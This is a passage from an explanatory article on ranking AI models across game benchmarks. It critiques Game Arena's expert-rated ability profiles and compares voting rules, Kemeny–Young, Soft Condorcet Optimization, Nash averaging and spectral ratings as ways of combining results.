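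The researchers' main reservation is about the Bradley–Terry assumption that a single strength is enough to describe each model. The results of Carbon, Opus 5 and Sol show how rough that description is. An alternative is to put each game's ratings on a common scale and average them, but then somebody has to choose the scale, which brings back the problem of bounds.

### Fifteen experts rate the games

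The ability profiles are meant to show what the single rating leaves out. Plomecka and colleagues recruited 15 AI research scientists with an interest in games, none of them an author of the paper. They rated how much each game demands of six abilities, from 0 (absent) to 5 (defining):

- search and planning, or looking several turns ahead
- tactical reasoning about immediate threats and constraints
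- spatial reasoning about the layout of the board
- social reasoning about other players' goals and intentions
- reasoning about hidden information, which the researchers call belief
- language

The experts skipped games they did not know. The table gives their average ratings, the number of raters and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha as in AI GameStore:

| Game | Planning | Tactical | Spatial | Social | Belief | Language | Raters | Alpha |
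|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4.93 | 4.13 | 3.87 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 15 | 0.81 |
| Checkers | 4.40 | 3.53 | 3.47 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 15 | 0.81 |
| Four in a Row | 4.50 | 3.79 | 3.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 14 | 0.82 |
| Dots and Boxes | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Lines of Action | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3 | 0.82 |
| Poker | 2.93 | 2.73 | 0.80 | 4.07 | 4.93 | 0.80 | 15 | 0.62 |
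| Dark Hex | 4.25 | 3.25 | 3.50 | 1.75 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 4 | 0.34 |
| Bargaining | 2.14 | 2.00 | 0.29 | 4.14 | 4.14 | 1.14 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Word Association | 1.22 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 3.89 | 3.11 | 4.56 | 9 | 0.67 |
| Coin Game | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 3 | 0.44 |

Overall agreement among the raters is 0.745, and they are more independent than AI GameStore's raters, who were three of its authors. But agreement is weak for some games. The four people who rated Dark Hex barely agreed, and the three who rated Coin Game agreed only slightly more. These are the only two games that place substantial demands on both the spatial and belief abilities, so they matter most for telling those abilities apart.

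The ratings also contain at least one clear error. Lines of Action got an average of 1.00 for belief, although the scale assigns 0 to games where both players see the whole board, as they do here.

### From ratings to a profile

The calculation has five steps, which Plomecka and colleagues number as equations 6 to 10. First, the average ratings in each row of the table become the game's list of demands, e_g. Second, a separate Bradley–Terry fit gives every model a new rating R in each game. This fit adds a penalty to the usual measure of error:

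penalty = 0.00001 × (sum of the squared ratings)

The penalty pulls ratings towards zero. Third, the difference between two ratings gives the chance p_ij that model i beats model j in that game. Fourth, the model's raw score on ability d is

s_id = average over games of [e_gd × average over opponents of (p_ij − 0.5)]

A model that beats its opponents at games that require planning therefore gets a high planning score. Suppose a model plays only chess and Word Association, and its average margin over its opponents is +0.010 in chess and −0.005 in Word Association. Its planning score is (4.93 × 0.010 − 1.22 × 0.005) / 2 = 0.0216, and its language score is (0.13 × 0.010 − 4.56 × 0.005) / 2 = −0.0108.

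The last step is min–max normalisation, separately for each ability, with the best and worst of the 39 models as the bounds.

### Six abilities or three?

The experts gave planning, tactical and spatial reasoning similar ratings in most games, so the three scores are largely the same weighted average. With the ratings in the table, a model's planning and tactical scores would correlate at 0.99 even if results in the ten games were unrelated and varied equally. Its planning and spatial scores would correlate at 0.97, as would its belief and social reasoning scores. Real results are related, which will usually raise these correlations. The profile's six scores therefore provide little more than three distinct measurements: board games, games with hidden information, and language.

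The language score mostly reflects one game, Word Association, which has 69% of all the language demand in the table, or 78% for a model that has not played poker. Its leaderboard ratings also span 706 points, compared with 317 for Bargaining and 439 for poker, so its real influence is probably even larger.

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 have no Word Association results in the November data, so their language scores come from Bargaining, poker and, to a small extent, chess. The formula also compresses their scores because it divides by the number of games played, whereas *SmartPlay* divides by the total demand. If a model beat its opponents by the same margin in every game, leaving out Word Association would cut its raw language score to about a third. Plomecka and colleagues report that Sol scores higher than Opus 5 on language, but in these data that comparison mainly reflects negotiation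 and poker.

For the same pair, the ability profiles do not always predict the winner. Opus 5 has higher planning, tactical and spatial scores than Sol, which fits its wins in four board games. But it lost all eight games of chess, which has the highest planning demand in the suite. Sol has the higher belief score but lost to Opus 5 by 25 to 15 in Dark Hex, where the opponent's stones are hidden.

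### Ratings squeezed almost to nothing

The penalty in the second step is so strong that the ratings for the profiles span only 0.6 to 9.9 Elo points, depending on the game, compared with 317 to 1,648 on the ordinary leaderboards for the same games. The order of the models hardly changes, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. But because the amount of compression differs between games, the final rescaling does not fully undo it.

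A game's influence on an ability score depends on its demand times the span of its ratings. A game with a demand of 5 and a span of 0.6 can move the score by up to 3 units, while one with a demand of 1 and a span of 9.9 can move it by up to 9.9. So a game that experts consider barely relevant could outweigh one they consider defining. In Bargaining, the fitting program also stopped after one step, which left the ratings at 0.43 of their proper size and more than halved the game's influence.

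The squeeze has another effect, which follows from the penalty formula. When all ratings are close to zero, the fit reduces to approximately

R ≈ 288 × (points scored − half the matches played) / N_g

A rating therefore grows with the number of matches as well as with the win rate. In a game with 10,000 records, a model that scores 90% over 200 matches gets a rating of about 2.3, and one that scores 90% over 600 matches gets about 6.9. The scheduler gives fewer matches to models that win or lose easily. Carbon played 3,739 matches in all, while the mid-ranked GPT-5.4 played 10,636. The profiles will therefore tend to understate the strongest models' lead. Using the ordinary leaderboard ratings, or averaging actual margins per match, would avoid this.

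### Reading the rescaled scores

Because scores are rescaled across the pool, when a new model sets a new maximum, the other models' scores fall even though they play no worse. Game Arena adds models every few weeks, so profiles from different releases are not comparable. The early Human Development Index, which took its bounds from observed values, had the same drawback.

Scores on different abilities are not comparable either, because each ability is rescaled by its own range. A model that scores 0.9 for language and 0.6 for planning is nearer the top of the pool's range in language, but its raw lead over the average model may be larger in planning. Plomecka and colleagues call the rescaling a display convention and warn against reading the results as absolute capability.

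Carbon loses most of its matches in Dots and Boxes, which has the second-highest spatial rating of the ten games, yet its profile is near the upper end on all six abilities, including spatial reasoning. The losses have little effect on its spatial score because Dots and Boxes accounts for only 15% of the spatial demand among the games Carbon played, and Carbon came first in the four other board games. Someone choosing a model for a spatial task would see a nearly perfect score and no sign of the losses, although they do appear in the separate leaderboards that Plomecka and colleagues also publish.

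## Treating games as voters: rankings without a common scale

Game Arena needs no score bounds because its models play each other. In most suites each model plays alone, so combining the scores means deciding how many lines in Tetris are worth one box in Sokoban. Voters in an election can rank candidates without a common unit for how much they like them. If we treat each game as a voter and use its results to rank the models from best to worst, nobody has to choose a minimum or maximum score.

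In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed treating games as voters, a method they called Voting-as-Evaluation. The hard part is choosing the voting rule that combines the games' rankings of the agents. For Atari, *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes sorting the agents by average score in each of the 57 games and then applying the rule to the 57 rankings.

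### Three models in a circle

Suppose three models finish in these places in three games:

| | Chess | Poker | Negotiation | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |

The simplest rule is majority comparison, which puts one model above another if it ranks higher in more games. This rule can produce a cycle, as when model A beats B in chess and negotiation, B beats C in chess and poker, and C beats A in poker and negotiation. Whichever model is ranked first, another beats it in two of the three games. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century. This example has no Condorcet winner, the name now given to a candidate that beats every other in pairwise comparison.

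Mean rank always produces a result. It is equivalent to the Borda count, which, with three models, awards two points for first place, one for second and none for third. In this example, all three models tie. The tie is fair, but it does not show that each model loses to one of the others in most games.

Cycles also occur within a single game. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives results for two versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program, Zen. The first version beat the second in 70% of games, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

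### A weak newcomer changes the winner

Mean rank has a worse problem than ties. In another invented example, seven games rank models A, B and C, and then a weak model D is added. The order is now A, B, C, D in five games and B, C, D, A in the other two.

| | Mean rank without D | Mean rank with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.57 | 1.86 |
| B | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| C | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| D | – | 3.71 |

Adding D moves B ahead of A, even though neither A's nor B's results have changed. D comes last in five games and third in two. A falls behind because D pushes it from third place to fourth in those two games.

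A Bradley–Terry model fit to the same comparisons also ranks A first without D and B first with D. Without D, A wins 10 of its 14 comparisons and B wins 9. Adding D brings A to 15 wins out of 21 and B to 16. Majority comparison ranks A first in both cases, because A ranks above each rival in five of the seven games.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can have all of a short list of reasonable properties. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem for benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models. The conditions are:

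- The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.
- If every task ranks X above Y, so does the final ranking.
- The final order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks order those two, and not on any other model.
- No single task determines the final ranking regardless of the rest.

Arrow also required the combined ranking to be complete and transitive, as *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) notes. Transitive means that if X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z. Every method has to break at least one of these conditions or use more than rankings:

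| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Mean rank | Independence from other models |
| Majority comparison | A transitive result in every case |
| Kemeny–Young (explained below) | Independence from other models |
| Ranking by one chosen game | The ban on a single deciding task |
| Average of scores | Nothing on this list, but it needs a common scale |

Arrow's theorem does not cover averages of scores, because averages use more than the order of the models in each game. Adding a model cannot change the order of two others if scores are scaled with fixed bounds, but it can if the bounds come from the pool of models.

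### The ranking with the fewest disagreements

The Kemeny–Young method handles cycles by comparing every possible final ranking with the games' rankings. For each one, it counts the pairs that each game puts in the opposite order and adds up the counts, then chooses the ranking with the lowest total. In the example with D, the order A, B, C, D differs on three pairs from each of the two games that rank them differently, for a total of 6. Putting B first and A second gives a total of 9, so A stays first. If a Condorcet winner exists, Kemeny–Young always puts it first.

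Kemeny–Young still breaks Arrow's independence condition, as we can see by applying it to another example from Zhang and Hardt. Four tasks rank three models in the order 1, 2, 3; three tasks rank them 2, 3, 1; and two rank them 3, 1, 2. If we compare only models 1 and 3, model 3 wins by five tasks to four. Including model 2 reverses their order, because the ranking with the fewest disagreements is then 1, 2, 3.

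Kemeny–Young also becomes impractical with many models, because 16 of them already have about 21 trillion possible orders. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, therefore replaced the count with a smooth approximation. Soft Condorcet Optimization (SCO) gives every model a rating θ. For each game and each pair in which the game ranks model a above model b, it adds

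penalty = 1 / (1 + e^((θ_a − θ_b) / T))

where T is a constant that sets how sharp the penalty is. The penalty is close to 0 if a's rating is well above b's, 0.5 if the two are equal and close to 1 if b's is well above a's. The total is therefore roughly the number of disagreements, and a computer can lower it step by step by adjusting the ratings.

Elo ratings come from a similar calculation with a different penalty, the negative logarithm of the predicted chance of the actual result. When a player beats an opponent rated 400 points higher, the Elo penalty is 2.4, and at 800 points it is 4.6. An SCO penalty never exceeds 1, so a few surprising results cannot move the ratings as far. Lanctot and colleagues prove that SCO ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one, which Elo does not guarantee. However, SCO ratings show only the order of the models, while Elo ratings also predict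 how often one model will beat another.

On 865 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public archive of preference data, SCO reversed an average of 0 to 4.3% of pairs relative to the exact Kemeny–Young ranking. In a simulated tournament, it recovered the true order better than the other methods tested when at least 59% of the data was missing. It also came closest to the best ranking in held-out results from 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, with 52,958 human players.

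*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) later used SCO to compare game-playing programs. It treated each of 19 held-out games as an independent voter on the candidate algorithms, and did the same with 360 synthesised games.

### Voting rules on Atari

The 2026 paper on active evaluation compares voting rules with averages and Elo when data are hard to collect. In each round, an algorithm picks a game and two agents, receives one score for each agent, and updates its ranking. Error is the share of pairs of agents ranked in the wrong order, averaged over 10,000 rounds.

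The first test used artificial data for eight agents and 50 tasks, with a known true ranking. The second simulated scores for eight players on the 57 Atari games, from published means and standard deviations. The players included a human, a random player and several learning algorithms. These are the errors over all eight, with the artificial tasks mostly agreeing with the true ranking:

| | Artificial data | Atari |
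|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Elo | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| SCO | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Nash averaging (explained below) | 8.8% | 10.6% |

(The figures for Nash averaging come from two versions of the method, since the Atari results include only the one that updates continuously.)

The plain average went from first on the artificial data to last on Atari. Every task in the artificial data had the same range of scores, so scale was not a problem. For Atari, Lanctot and colleagues rescaled each game so that the worst agent's mean became 0 and the best agent's became 100. If one agent scores far above the rest in a game, this rescaling squeezes the others together near 0, and the differences between them hardly affect the average.

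However, the Atari test favours SCO. Nobody knows the true ranking of the eight players, so the researchers used the ranking with the fewest disagreements across the 57 games, which is what SCO approximates. When the average ranks a player higher for winning by a large margin, the test may count that as an error. The result shows that averages and voting rules order the same Atari players quite differently, but it can't show which order is better.

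When the artificial tasks disagreed more with each other, the best approach was instead to repeatedly choose a smaller set of tasks meant to represent the full set proportionally, and to collect most of the data from those. This approach's error in finding and ordering the top three agents was 3.7%, compared with 4.9% for the plain average and 6.3% for SCO.

### Nash averaging: a game about games

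Each game gets one vote, so five similar board games get five votes. Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging so that adding a copy of a game would change nothing. It calculates the weights of the games from the results.

An agent player chooses an agent, and a task player chooses a game. The agent player wants that agent to score high in that game, and the task player wants it to score low. Both can randomise their choices. In a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing strategy. The task player's equilibrium probabilities become the weights of the games, and an agent's rating is its weighted average score.

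In an invented example with three agents and two games, the task player chooses game 1 a third of the time and game 2 two-thirds of the time:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Plain average | Plain average with three copies of game 2 | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Z | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If game 2 appears three times, the plain average moves Y ahead of X. The Nash average stays the same because the copies give the task player no new options. Together, the copies still get two-thirds of the weight, and how it is divided among them doesn't affect the result.

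The same idea works for agents that play each other. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. All three should have the same rating. Adding a copy of C gives B another opponent it usually beats and A another it usually loses to. A Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of matches then rates B about 180 Elo points above A, although A wins 99% of their matches. Nash averaging still rates all the agents equally. This difference matters for leaderboards that list several similar versions of a model.

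Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari games. The agents included a human, a random player and a player that did nothing. The human tied for first place with the best learning algorithms in the Nash average. They concluded that algorithms had appeared to outperform humans on Atari because the suite contained too many games that suited the algorithms and too few that tested specifically human skills.

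The tie doesn't justify that conclusion. Every agent that the agent player uses in equilibrium gets the same top rating, as X and Y do above, so there is always a tie when the agent player mixes several agents. The human tied because it was useful against some of the heavily weighted games. The result is also out of date, because Agent57 later beat the human reference in all 57 games, and no weighting of the games could make those two tie.

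### Objections to Nash averaging

Nash averaging still needs a common scale. Balduzzi and colleagues used the lowest and highest scores in each game as bounds. In the example above, doubling the upper bound of game 1 would halve every agent's score there and raise the game's weight from a third to a half.

The weight can also end up on very few games. The usual way of calculating an equilibrium gives weight to no more games than there are agents, so with 20 agents, at most 20 of the 54 games count. Suppose the example gets a third game, with fixed bounds, in which X scores 0.01, Y 0.02 and Z 0.05. The task player will always choose this game, because every agent does worst there. Z then comes first because of a game that every agent plays badly. Rescaling by the best and worst agents would prevent this failure, but it would make the scores depend on which other agents are in the pool.

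Lanctot and colleagues blame this pessimism for the method's poor results on their artificial data, where the weights moved to tasks that were hard for the agents but whose rankings could be far from the true one. They suspect the same happened on Atari. There, 15 of the 57 games reverse the overall order of at least eight of the 28 pairs of agents, so putting most of the weight on a few of those games would distort the result.

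Small changes in the data can also cause large jumps. In a case adapted from Balduzzi and colleagues, agent 1 beats agent 2 in 82% of matches, agent 2 beats agent 3 in 82%, and agents 1 and 3 are almost even. If agent 3 is slightly better than agent 1, the three form a cycle and get equal ratings. If agent 1 is slightly better, it beats both others, and agent 2 falls about 260 Elo points behind even though its own results have barely changed.

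Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer other weights, and it works best with a varied set of agents. The weights also depend on which agents are included, so adding an agent can change the order of the others, as it can with mean rank.

Using only each game's ranking of the models avoids the problem of scale. In maximal lotteries, a voting method, two players each choose a model. The payoff is the number of games in which the first player's model ranks higher minus the number in which the second player's does. In the chess, poker and negotiation example, each model gets a probability of one-third. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes Nash averaging as a rediscovery of this method that extends it to other payoffs.

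### Finding redundant games

Nash averaging infers redundancy from results, so two games look like copies if every model scores the same in both. Kaisers, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Ratings*, look at the content of the tasks instead. They use a language model to turn each test question into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. Questions in a crowded region then receive less weight:

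weight of question i = v_i · (C + γI)⁻¹ · v_i / d

v_i is the embedding, d is its length, and C summarises how densely the questions cover each direction. I is the identity matrix, and the constant γ keeps the calculation stable where there are few questions. When γ is zero, exact copies of a question together get the weight of one question.

The paper's small example has three unrelated questions. A generalist scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, and a specialist scores 0, 0 and 1. With two more copies of the third question, the generalist's plain average falls from 0.57 to 0.38 and the specialist's rises from 0.33 to 0.60. Their spectral averages stay at 0.57 and 0.33. Near-copies are harder to handle. In a simulation with 100 original questions, adding about 100 near-copies put the wrong model first under a plain average, while it took about 10,000 to do so under the spectral average.

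The researchers then examined MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. They found 740 exact or near-copies, including 106 questions that appear twice. Correcting for them reversed the order of only 21 of the 2,850 pairs among 76 models and left the order of the leading models unchanged. Redundancy may be common in a large test without having much effect, but a suite of ten games can tolerate much less of it.

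Nobody has tested spectral ratings on a game suite, and it is unclear how to embed a game. Expert ratings of what each game demands, like Game Arena's, could serve as the embedding. If Game Arena's five board games counted as exact copies and its other five games as unrelated, the board games' combined weight would fall from a half to a sixth. But Gemini 4 Carbon came first in four of those board games and last in the fifth, so games that experts consider similar can produce very different results.

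Benchmarks vary widely in how redundant their tasks' results are. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares 16 AI systems on the individual tasks of 52 benchmarks. In HumanEvalFix, a set of 164 programming tasks, one principal component explains 86% of the variation. In CyberGym, a security benchmark, 70% of the tasks provide largely independent information.

Designers can also avoid redundancy when they choose the games. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* proposes starting from a defined scope and extracting a finite family of games that covers it. A second chess variant would then add little coverage, so there would be no reason to include it. Because general ability has no fixed scope, the paper suggests exploring the space of possible games gradually, through a process inspired by evolution. Like spectral ratings, this approach depends on a good measure of how similar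 two games are.

### Diverse tasks, unstable rankings

Removing redundant games can make the overall ranking less stable, because the remaining games' rankings differ more. Zhang and Hardt examined 18 language and image benchmarks and found that the more a benchmark's tasks differed in how they ranked models, the easier it was to change the overall ranking.

Their measure of diversity is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings look random. For the seven benchmarks that average scores, they measured sensitivity by replacing some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models but should leave their order within the task alone. They then searched for the mixture of replacements that changed the overall ranking most:

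| | Diversity | Pairs reversed | Largest move, as a share of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs reversed and at 0.77 with the largest move. The other 11 benchmarks rank models by how often they beat each other across tasks, which is equivalent to ranking them by mean rank. For these, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and added weaker ones. The correlations were lower, at 0.61 and 0.50, but the effects were large. In one image benchmark with 26 models, adding weaker models reversed 40% of the pairs at the top, so my example with model D is plausible.

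The first test is harsher than it sounds, because replacing 99% of a task's answers cuts its weight in the average to about a hundredth, which few people would call an irrelevant change. Under a more realistic limit of 50%, OpenLLM still had 13% of its pairs reversed. Part of the trade-off is unavoidable. If every task produces the same ranking, no choice of weights can change the result, and the more the rankings differ, the more the weights matter.

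A stable ranking is not necessarily a good sign for a game suite, since five nearly identical board games would produce one. *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), a free software package, lets designers measure the diversity and sensitivity of their own benchmarks.

### What rankings lose

Like Game Arena's rating, a ranking ignores margins. If model P beats model Q by one percentage point in three games and loses by 50 points in the other two, every rule that counts games puts P first, while the average score puts Q far ahead. Neither result is wrong, but someone who needs a model that can play all five games would want to know about the two large losses.

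Rankings also turn small, noisy differences between models into full places in the order, as in the middle of Game Arena's table. Treating models as tied unless the data clearly separate them would help, but it would leave more pairs undecided.

Rankings also hide progress. The best ARC-AGI-3 score went from almost zero to perfect within months, but a ranking puts the leading model first at either score. Keeping old models in the pool shows that newer ones have overtaken them, but not by how much. A human player, which both Atari studies included, is a more useful marker. The ranking then shows which models place above that person, but not whether they did so by a single point or by a factor of ten.
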